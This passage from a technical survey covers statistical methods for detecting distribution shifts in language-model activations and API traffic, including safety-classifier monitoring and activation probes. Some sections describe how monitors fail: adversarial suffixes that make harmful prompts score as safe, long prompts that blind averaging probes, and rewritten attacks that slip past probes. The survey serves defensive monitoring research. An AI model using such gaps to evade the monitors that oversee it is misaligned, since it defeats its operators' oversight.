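where ε_t is standard normal noise. Each similarity is multiplied by the weights of its two tokens. Neighboring tokens have similar weights, so the simulated values of MMD² reflect the dependence between them. In the experiments ρ was 0.37, which means that the correlation between weights falls to about 2% over four tokens. That covers local dependence, such as grammar, but not a topic that runs through the whole answer.

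Oblovatny and colleagues compared the wild bootstrap with ordinary shuffling on three models and three datasets. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The wild bootstrap did better in seven of the nine comparisons, usually by 0.01 to 0.03 but in one case by much more (0.78 against 0.65). AUC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so these results do not show whether either method keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level.

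### Massive activations

In many language models, a few features take very large values on a few tokens. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that these massive activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size within a layer and can stay nearly constant across inputs.

The extreme values occur mainly in the middle of the network. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, the following layers pass them along, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the values appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31.

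In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the cause to a single number in the input to an early feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this number was about 8.8 on the first token, while the other 2,047 were all below 2 in absolute value. The block turned this input into outputs of up to about 400. The prompts were random strings of five tokens, so the effect did not depend on meaningful text. They found the same mechanism in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

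Including first tokens can therefore distort a whole sample. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on this effect. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first of 500 tokens has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 95%.

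They also stopped one model, LLaMA3 8B, from producing massive activations. An entropy measure of how evenly the activations spread over different directions then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits in the middle layers, where it normally drops to 0.02. One token therefore accounts for much of the low entropy normally seen in those layers.

An operator can leave out the first token of every conversation, as long as the same rule applies to both the reference sample and the window. Using only the last token of each prompt usually has the same effect, although massive activations also occur on some other tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation. Each model is worth checking separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), for example, describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimizer.

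### Features that dominate distances

A feature that always equals 400 doesn't affect the distance between two points, because its values cancel when the points are subtracted, but a feature with a very large variance can determine the distance almost by itself.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four older language models with 768 features. They removed the features with the most variance and checked how well the remaining distances predicted the original ones. In the ninth layer of GPT-2, the distances left after removing three features explained only 0.2% of the variation in the originals. In the last layer of BERT, they explained 99%, so the problem depends on the model and the layer. The features that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions.

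One such feature can greatly reduce MMD's power. Suppose that one of 4,096 independent features has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That feature contributes 71% of the average squared distance and raises the bandwidth set by the median heuristic from 90 to about 131. MMD then needs more than 400 million points per sample to detect a new correlation of 0.8 between two of the other features, compared with 2.9 million when all the variances are equal.

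Standardizing solves this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it also brought the models' similarity scores closer to human judgments. Standardizing is unnecessary for KS tests and correlations, because rescaling a feature does not change their results.

Another option is the L1 distance, which adds absolute differences instead of squared ones. In the example, the large feature contributes only 2.4% of the average L1 distance. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that dominant features also explain why similarity measures disagree across nineteen text encoders.

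### Effective dimension

Features can also be strongly correlated, so that most of the variance lies in a few directions even after standardizing. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, measures this. For a covariance matrix Σ it is

(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance it is 4,096, and if all the points lie on a line it is 1.

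The effective dimension is often much smaller than the number of features. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, studied eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the last layer of Qwen-14B, the effective dimension was 0.4% to 0.7% of its maximum, or roughly 20 to 36 if the maximum is the layer's width of 5,120. In all eight models, it was lowest in the middle layers. The calculation pooled the tokens of each prompt, so massive activations probably explain part of that drop.

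Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found similarly low values in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the directions most closely tied to the model's prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width. After Guda removed those directions, what remained had only 28 to 64 effective dimensions.

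The effective dimension may be higher on ordinary traffic, because these studies used limited sets of prompts. Small samples also understate it. With 100 points, the estimate would be about 97 even if the true value were 4,096. Measures of dimension can disagree too. In five of the seven models in *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), the dimension of small neighborhoods of points fell with depth, while a measure of the whole dataset's dimension rose.

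The theorems about kernel tests in high dimension apply less well when the effective dimension is low, because distances vary more. For normal data, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/effective dimension) times its mean. With an effective dimension of 40, the standard deviation is 22% of the mean, which is enough for the kernel's curvature to matter.

The benefit is limited to high-variance directions. Suppose 40 independent features have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 4,056 have a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives an effective dimension of about 41. Two features in one group then acquire a correlation of 0.8. The table shows how many points MMD with the median heuristic needs in each sample to detect the change with 80% power.

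| Location of the correlated pair | Original features | Standardized features |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 40 high-variance features | 3,000 | 2.9 million |
| Among the 4,056 low-variance features | 270 billion | 2.9 million |

Standardizing makes the shift in the low-variance features about 100,000 times easier to detect and the other shift about 1,000 times harder. An operator who doesn't know where to expect a shift can run the test with and without standardizing and divide the significance level between the two.

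Low-variance directions can affect a model's output. Guda found that the direction for the model's predicted token was nearly orthogonal to the directions with the most variance. Intervening on the low-variance part of the activations also changed what the models wrote. A test that responds only to the highest-variance directions could therefore miss changes that affect the output.

Standardizing correlated features separately leaves the variance unequal across directions. Whitening equalizes it by rotating the data to its principal components and then standardizing those. The effective dimension then equals the number of features, so the data resemble the setting Yan and Zhang analyzed, where MMD needs very large samples to detect sparse changes in dependence.

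Whitening can also cause false alarms. If an operator estimates the covariance matrix from 10,000 reference points with 4,096 features and then whitens those same points, their variance is exactly 1 in every direction. New points from the same distribution have an average variance of about 1.69, because the estimated matrix fits the reference points too closely. The operator should estimate the matrix from separate data or repeat the whitening in every shuffle.

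Chakraborty and colleagues suggest tracking the effective dimension as a warning sign in deployment. It can reveal a broad change in how variance is distributed, but not a small change in dependence. In the correlated-pair example, the effective dimension falls only from 4,096 to 4,094.7.

### Computing costs

A test's running time depends on the number of points n in each sample and the number of features d. Per-feature tests have to sort n values for each feature. Comparing correlations requires updating a d × d matrix for each point, after which the point can be discarded.

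MMD compares all pairs of points. With 10,000 points in each sample, the full similarity matrix has 20,000 rows and columns and takes up 1.6 GB. With a million points in each sample, it takes up 16 TB.

Random-feature MMD avoids the matrix. For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth γ, it draws D random directions w_j, whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 2/γ², and D random angles b_j between 0 and 2π. Each point x then gets D new features,

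φ_j(x) = √2 cos(w_j·x + b_j).

The average of φ_j(x)φ_j(y) over the D features approximates the kernel k(x, y), so MMD² is approximately the squared difference between the two samples' means for each feature, averaged over the features. An operator can update these means as data arrive, without comparing pairs of points.

The table compares the costs for 4,096 features stored as 4-byte numbers. The operation counts are approximate and do not include any shuffling.

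| Test | Operations grow with | Operations, n = 1 million | Memory, n = 10,000 | Memory, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-feature KS | nd log n | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 GB | 33 GB |
| Pairwise correlations | nd² | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Random-feature MMD, D = 4,096 | ndD | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Classifier with 1,000 hidden units, ten passes over half the data | n × weights × passes | 1 × 10¹⁴ | under 0.1 GB | under 0.1 GB |
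| Full MMD | n²d | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 GB | 16 TB |

Histograms with 1,000 bins per feature would reduce the memory for the KS tests from 33 GB to about 33 MB, with some loss of precision.

Tracking correlations takes little computation compared with running the model. A model with seven billion parameters performs about seven billion multiplications per token. Updating the covariance matrix for one layer adds about 17 million, or 0.2%. Doing this for all 32 layers adds about 8%.

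Random features also work well for shuffling whole conversations, because the operator can store one list of sums per conversation and shuffle the lists. For 4,000 conversations and 4,096 random features, the lists take up about 66 MB, however many tokens the conversations contain.

The approximation adds noise, so with 4,096 random features the test needs about twice as many points as full MMD to detect the correlated pair. With 40,960 features, it needs only about 15% more points than full MMD, but it takes ten times as much computation as with 4,096.

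Zakharov and colleagues timed several tests on a GPU, using data with 128 and 1,024 features and up to 32,768 points in total. MMD ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes than the nearest-neighbor tests. Their own test, ASK-NN, only has to find the neighbors of the reference points. This saves time if the reference sample is much smaller than the window, but in monitoring the reference sample is usually larger.

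### Limits from computation and limits from data

More computing power helps only if the operator already has enough data. Full MMD needs 2.9 million points per sample for the correlated pair, and comparing them takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second could finish in about 12 minutes if it processed the similarity matrix in blocks instead of storing it.

Collecting the data is harder. The operator needs one token from each of 2.9 million conversations, or 500 tokens from each of about 295,000 conversations if the design effect of 50.9 applies. Random-feature MMD reduces the computation but not the number of conversations. A scan of correlations needs one token from each of 77 conversations per sample.

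The time needed to scan for parity constraints rises steeply with the number of features in each group. Checking the signs of all triples of features in 100 points per sample takes about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, which is well under a second on the same GPU, but groups of five would take about five hours and groups of six about five months.

### Choosing the features

The raw features of an activation vector are often called neurons. Principal components are a common alternative, and the first 50 or so may account for most of the variance. Keeping only those reduces the computation every test needs, but it discards the low-variance directions in which Guda found effects on the output.

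A sparse autoencoder provides a different set of features to test. It is a network trained to reconstruct each token's activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. Each feature is a weighted sum of the neurons, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as legal language, which makes an alarm easier to interpret.

Sparse features can turn a joint shift into a marginal one. Suppose a sparse feature is the sum of features 1 and 2, divided by √2, and is active when this value exceeds 2. It is active on 2.3% of tokens when the two features are independent and on 6.8% when their correlation is 0.8. If the autoencoder has 65,536 sparse features, a Bonferroni-corrected test of how often each is active would need about 1,400 points per sample to detect the change.

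However, the autoencoder learns its directions from data collected before the shift. In this example, features 1 and 2 are unrelated in that data, so nothing in it would lead the autoencoder to learn their sum. Sparse features are more useful when a concept is spread over many neurons. If the concept becomes more common, each neuron's distribution changes slightly, but the distribution of a single sparse feature may change a lot.

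Sparse features can also become dependent on each other. Suppose one feature is active in the 1% of conversations that involve chemistry, and another in the 1% that involve role play. If they are independent, both are active in 1 in 10,000 conversations. Users might start to put chemistry questions inside role play, so that both are active in 10 in 10,000, while each feature is still active in 1% of conversations. Per-feature tests would miss this change. The 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs, and detecting the change by testing every pair would take about 70,000 conversations per sample.

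The autoencoder also doesn't reconstruct all of each activation vector. Training it to minimize squared error favors high-variance directions, so a shift in lower-variance directions may affect only the part it doesn't reconstruct. Adding the size of the reconstruction error as one more feature would let the tests detect some of these shifts.

A simpler approach is to average the activation vectors over each conversation, which gives one point per conversation and removes the dependence between tokens. Averaging preserves changes in correlation quite well. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.8 on every token and the tokens are independent, their averages also have a correlation of 0.8.

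Averaging hides more complicated changes because averages of many tokens are close to normally distributed. Under the parity constraint on three normal features, the product of the features averages 0.51 instead of 0. When each feature is averaged over 500 independent tokens and rescaled to variance 1, the product averages only 0.023. Averaging also shrinks the effect of rare events. If one token in 500 is ten standard deviations from its usual value, the conversation's average moves by only 0.02 of those standard deviations.

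### Tests on hidden states

Several teams have used two-sample statistics on language model activations, which they call hidden states, to detect hallucinations. In the study described earlier, Oblovatny and colleagues compared the outputs of individual attention heads with those of whole layers. Each head is a part of a layer that combines information from other tokens in its own way. The method used at most six heads, chosen using labeled examples.

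Heads did at least as well as layers in eleven of twelve comparisons. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the AUC for LLaMA-2-7B was 0.78 with heads and 0.55 with layers. But the result depends heavily on which heads the researchers choose. In some tests, they chose heads using a different kind of dataset, about whether one sentence contradicts another. The AUC for Mistral-7B on SQuAD was then between 0.85 and 0.86 with two such datasets and 0.41 with a third. An operator who monitors for unknown shifts has no labeled examples to guide the choice of heads.

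Zakharov and colleagues ran ASK-NN in the same setting, with the prompt's tokens as the reference sample. If many of those tokens have another prompt token as their nearest neighbor, the answer's tokens lie apart from the prompt's. The researchers treat this separation as a sign of hallucination. The table shows the AUC for ASK-NN and three other tests.

| Model and dataset | Difference in means | MMD | Older nearest-neighbor test | ASK-NN |
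|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, news summaries | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, news summaries | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

ASK-NN did better than MMD in five of the six cases, but in most of them the difference was no larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.07. Dependent tokens and uneven variance can make ASK-NN's normal approximation inaccurate, so Zakharov and colleagues suggest resampling blocks of tokens instead.

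In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) compare a model's answer with other answers to the same prompt. They generate five answers at each of ten temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is) and compute MMD² between the original answer and each group of five. If the original answer is faithful, they expect MMD² to rise steadily with temperature or dip only slightly. They treat a deep dip as a sign of hallucination.

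They tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With hidden states from a middle layer, the AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.57, so the method did little better than chance at best. A combination of several kinds of features, including attention patterns, reached AUCs of 0.62, 0.52 and 0.75 on the three models. It requires 50 extra answers for every prompt.

On one model, Gemma-3-4B, the Gaussian kernel had an AUC of exactly 0.500 with both versions of the hidden states. That would happen if every prompt received the same score. The cause could be a bandwidth that did not fit the scale of the hidden states, which would make nearly all similarities close to 0 or nearly all close to 1.

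These experiments are only indirect evidence about monitoring. A prompt and its answer differ in many ways even when the answer is correct, so the null hypothesis that their tokens come from the same distribution is rarely true. The scores can still rank answers by how suspicious they are, but they do not show how often a test would raise a false alarm when comparing two windows of ordinary traffic.

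## Continuous monitoring: repeated tests, harmless drift and evidence from language models

A daily test of one layer at level 0.05 produces about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Testing 32 layers would produce about 584 a year, although many would fall on the same days because all the layers process the same traffic. False alarms can also come in long runs if every window is compared with the same reference sample and that sample is slightly unusual.

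### Setting an alarm budget

The simplest remedy is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the test level to match. Daily tests on 32 layers will produce an average of one false alarm a year if each test uses a level of 1/11,680, or about 0.000086. At that level, a one-sided test with an approximately normal statistic needs about 3.4 times as many data points to keep 80% power as it would at 0.05. A permutation test would need at least 11,679 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

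Another option is to set the false-alarm rate for a whole stream of data. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran a monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This accounts for the overlap between successive windows, whose effect would be hard to calculate directly. But the threshold is imprecise because it depends on the two or three largest of 50 values. Across the study's four classifiers, the monitor raised an alarm on between 2.0% and 9.5% of streams without a shift.

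### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A daily test forgets yesterday's result. If a shift is too small to detect in one day's data, waiting helps only because the test gets more chances to be lucky. Change-point statistics instead carry evidence forward. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the day's test statistic, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nothing has changed. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days. The operator raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

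With k = 0.5 and h = 4.07, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once a year. If a shift raises the average of z_t from 0 to 1, CUSUM detects it after about 8.5 days on average, while a daily test with the same false-alarm rate takes about 27 days. If the shift raises the average to 3, both take about two days.

Leong found a similar advantage in a simulation where a small share of harmful prompts entered harmless traffic. CUSUM detected a 4% share 80% of the time, after about 930 prompts. A KS test on a sliding window of 100 scores needed a 20% share to reach the same detection rate. The comparison somewhat favors CUSUM because every detector started exactly when the contamination did, and in practice nobody knows when contamination starts.

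### Testing by betting

Testing by betting measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. Before each data point arrives, the gambler stakes part of their wealth on what it will look like, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. Without a shift, no strategy can make the wealth grow on average, so a large gain is evidence that one has occurred.

If the gambler starts with 1 unit, Ville's inequality gives

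P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the average final wealth cannot exceed 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. The gambler can use all past data to set each stake, but not the data point being bet on.

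The correlated pair gives a short example. Features 1 and 2 have the same sign in half of all conversations before the shift and in about 80% afterwards. Suppose the gambler always stakes half of their wealth on a match. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the signs match and by 0.5 if they don't, which averages 1 when there is no shift. A typical run after the shift might go like this:

| Conversations so far | Matches so far | Wealth |
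|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 12 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 13 | 24.3 |

The wealth passes 20 at the 16th conversation. On average, its logarithm grows by 0.18 per conversation after the shift, so an alarm typically takes about 17 conversations.

A gambler who doesn't know which pair will change can divide the starting unit equally among all 8,386,560 pairs and bet on each separately. The combined bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. The pair that changes starts with a tiny fraction of the wealth, but the money bet on it grows exponentially, so the alarm takes only about 105 conversations. Bets that use the features' values instead of just their signs could cut this to about 37, if the gambler knew in advance that the new correlation would be 0.8.

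The guarantee makes a late shift slower to detect, because each conversation before the shift tends to shrink the wealth. After 100 of them, the gambler who stakes half each time on the right pair typically has less than a millionth of a unit left, and needs about 80 conversations after the shift to get back to 1.

The solution is to start a new gambler with 1 unit at every data point. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe two ways to combine the gamblers. CUSUM takes the largest wealth and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure takes the total, which follows

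M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ_t r_t),

where r_t is the return on the latest bet and λ_t is the size of the stake. The guarantee is now weaker. The average time to a false alarm is at least as long as the threshold, counted in data points, but there is no longer a bound for all time. With 1,000 conversations a day, a threshold of 365,000 allows at most about one false alarm a year. The gambler who knows the right pair would then detect the shift after about 71 conversations, however late it comes.

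### Betting without knowing the fair odds

Fair odds depend on the distribution before the shift, which operators can only estimate from a reference sample. Suppose the signs match in 51% of ordinary conversations but the estimate is 50%, a typical error with 2,500 reference conversations. A gambler who learns to stake 2% of their wealth each time would exploit this error and reach 20 units after about 15,000 conversations, even though the distribution has not changed.

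Leong measured the effect in short streams of 500 scores. The betting test had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.8% when it used the true average, and between 1.0% and 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores. It also detected abrupt shifts more slowly than a simpler sliding-window KS test with the same reference data, taking 35.7 steps on average compared with 27.5.

Zhou and colleagues estimate the fair odds from a separate calibration set. They prove that the guarantee on false alarms holds in the limit as this set grows. In their experiments 30 observations were enough, though months of monitoring would presumably require more.

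Their gambler also learns what to bet on. At each step it estimates when a change might have taken place, trains a classifier to separate the data before and after that point, and bets on the classifier's score for the next observation. They tried this on three kinds of data:

- restaurant reviews, where the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%
- bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common
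- clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known update

The adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed score. Even a fixed direction written to describe the true change in the reviews did badly, which suggests it is hard to turn a correct guess about a shift into a good statistic. For the reviews, the fastest adaptive monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and bet on the answers. For the clinical notes, where the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, betting on embeddings was faster.

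The embedding version uses logistic regression and looks for a change in the average embedding, so it would miss the correlated pair.

### When every test rejects

The problems so far arise when the distribution is unchanged, but real traffic always changes. Students return to school, a news story breaks, and people ask different questions at weekends. With a million conversations in each sample, a KS test at level 0.05 can detect a shift of 0.005 standard deviations in a single feature. At that sample size, nearly every comparison will correctly reject the null hypothesis.

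Leong showed that harmless variety in traffic can make a calibrated threshold unreliable. The KS monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on traffic similar to its calibration data, but 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The results for CUSUM conflict. In one run nearly every harmless stream raised an alarm, while in another the false-alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. CUSUM is designed to be sensitive to small, lasting differences. In the earlier example, a harmless offset of a quarter of a standard deviation would cut the average time between false alarms from a year to about 81 days.

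The significance, size and harm of a shift are separate matters. A shift is significant if chance is an unlikely explanation, large if the distributions differ a lot, and harmful if the system does its job worse. Suppose the share of Portuguese prompts rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. With a million prompts in each sample, this shift is highly significant but tiny. A rise to 20% would be large, but harmless if the model answers equally well in Portuguese. If one user in a thousand learns a trick for extracting dangerous instructions, the shift is small but harmful.

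Operators can set a tolerance and test only for shifts that exceed it. For the share of Portuguese prompts, they could raise an alarm only when a confidence interval for the change lies entirely above one percentage point. A tolerance for MMD² is harder to choose because its units are hard to interpret. A practical alternative is to compute MMD² between many pairs of past days without problems, and to raise an alarm only when today's value is unusually high compared with those values. The comparison has to use whole days, because random batches from one pool of old traffic would leave out the ordinary differences between days, such as a Monday and a Saturday.

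No threshold of this kind can identify a harmful shift, because the distribution of the inputs does not show how good the answers are.

### Monitoring the error rate

The alternative is to monitor the errors themselves. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that defines harm in terms of the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers. Let R₀ be the model's average loss under normal conditions and R̄_t its running average since monitoring began. A shift is harmful if

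R̄_t > R₀ + ε,

where ε is the deterioration that the operator will tolerate. The method computes an upper confidence bound on R₀ and a lower bound on R̄_t that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. A dramatic change in topics causes no alarm if the error rate stays the same.

The difficulty is getting correct answers to compare with. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number needed by letting another model label most of the data. Their estimate of the loss at each step is

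η × (average loss on unlabeled data, using the model's labels) + (average true loss on labeled data) − η × (average loss on labeled data, using the model's labels).

The last two terms correct the labeling model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the labeling model, and the method can learn η from earlier data.

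In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabeled questions at each step. From step 200, they added questions that the model could not answer, and the running error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the method that used only true labels. The alarm came earlier with a better labeling model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. In a similar experiment on increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm.

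The gain from the extra labels is therefore small compared with the total delay. Part of that delay comes from the running average. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, and the tolerance is two percentage points. Even with perfect measurements, the running average would take another 91 days to cross the limit. An operator could restart the average every month, but the false-alarm budget would have to cover all the restarts.

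A test for any shift may be the only early warning for a bank that learns about defaults a year late, or for a chatbot whose answers nobody checks. It can also find problems that the chosen loss does not measure, such as someone copying a model through its API, who may receive excellent answers. Error monitoring makes more sense when labels arrive quickly and the operator can define an error, because fewer of its alarms will be about harmless changes. Operators can combine the two by using shift alarms to choose which conversations people check first.

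### Safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment used four safety classifiers, which score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. It covered five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 combinations. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a shifted set such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream.

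All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. Leong counts 86.8% of them as detections and excludes the rest, because their alarm came before the shift or a matching stream without a shift also triggered one. With windows of 100, detection took 40 prompts on average, but the delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with a classifier based on DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while prompts with adversarial suffixes took 37 with the DeBERTa classifier and 28 with ShieldGemma.

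The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so this was a large change that the scores were designed to show. It was also easy to detect with MMD. On a subset of 120 streams, MMD on the classifiers' internal embeddings detected every shift in the first full window. Neither result shows whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

A smaller experiment tested a deliberately harmful shift, using 22 prompts with suffixes that had caused the DeBERTa classifier to score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier's scores detected the shift in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. The same prompts raised the scores of another classifier, Llama Guard, and the monitor on those scores detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. Monitoring a model's output may therefore miss attacks that succeed against that model.

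Changes in the frequency of each answer are easier to detect. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitored language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. They used a chi-squared test to compare the model's last 50 choices with the usual frequencies. Some categories became more common in some of the shifts, which is the label shift that black box detection was designed for. The test detected 95–99% of these shifts, while monitors based on confidence and embeddings missed them.

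### Searching API traffic for attackers

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a way to detect customers who send thousands of queries to train a copy of a model. Each query may look ordinary, so the detector tests windows of 1,500 queries. It embeds every query and compares the window with past harmless traffic using MMD, averaged over four bandwidths.

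They compared MMD with six other detectors, which they adapted to the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far points lie from the mean of the reference data, accounting for its covariance. DATE detects anomalous text. SEAT and PRADA come from earlier work on model theft. The table shows results for four of the six, averaged over 14 pairs of attacker and normal traffic.

| Detector | False alarms | 5% attacker queries | 10% attacker queries | 25% attacker queries |
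|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

MMD had by far the fewest false alarms and detected the most attacks, except when only 5% of the queries came from attackers. Mahalanobis distance detected more attacks in that case, but it also raised an alarm on one in seven harmless windows, so the methods were not compared at equal false-alarm rates. MMD's threshold was probably stricter than its nominal 5% false-alarm rate implies, because the researchers set it using single comparisons but then averaged 20 comparisons for each new window, which reduces random variation.

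MMD's success fits the theory. Attackers asked about particular subjects, which shifts the average embedding, and MMD is good at detecting differences in means. The comparison did not include a per-feature test or a simple test of means, so it does not show whether either would have been enough.

In a separate test on five of the pairs, where 5% of queries came from attackers, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the share of attacks MMD detected from 1.2% to 74.4%.

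The method also depends on a clean reference sample. When 5% of the reference data came from attackers, 62.7% of harmless windows triggered an alarm, while windows with 5% attacker queries almost never did because they matched the reference. Operators who automatically update the reference to keep up with harmless drift run this risk, since a patient attacker's queries can become part of the reference.

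### Model updates

When developers update a model, its activations change even on identical text. An operator has to run the stored reference texts through the new model before comparing activations, or every test will reject. The size of this change may not be a reliable warning sign.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested that idea on individual questions. They looked for questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. One of their candidate signals was representation drift, the angle-based distance between the two models' final-layer activations on the same text. They could measure it for only three updates, because it requires the two models' activation vectors to have the same length.

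Representation drift was nearly useless (AUC at most 0.59) on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but it was the most useful signal for two of the updates on the harder MATH set. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, and no signal was best in every case. A large change in activations is therefore weak evidence that an answer got worse.

### Probes that fail on long prompts

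Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, for instance to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their accuracy can drop sharply after an ordinary change in how people use the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on very long ones, which they built by combining requests with large amounts of code.

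| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum over tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, maximum over short stretches | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe failed because it averages over all tokens. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about 0.1% of the average. Taking the maximum over all tokens finds the request, but it also flags nearly half of ordinary long prompts, since one misleading token is enough to trigger it. Averaging within stretches of ten tokens and taking the highest average avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Neither remedy solves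 every problem, and the probe that uses short stretches still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

An operator could notice this shift by counting tokens, without computing statistics on activations. But they could not tell from the count that the probe had stopped working. They would need to test the probe on long prompts known to be attacks.

### Tracing an alarm to its source

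Per-feature tests, correlation scans and classifiers show where to look after an alarm. MMD gives only a number, but an operator can repeat it on groups of features, such as single layers, to see which groups differ.

Zhou and colleagues' yes-or-no questions are more informative because people can read them. In the hospital data, the answers showed that doctors had to restructure the AI's notes or remove unneeded text less often after the update, which matched the doctors' own reports. Such questions can still identify something that merely accompanies the real cause.

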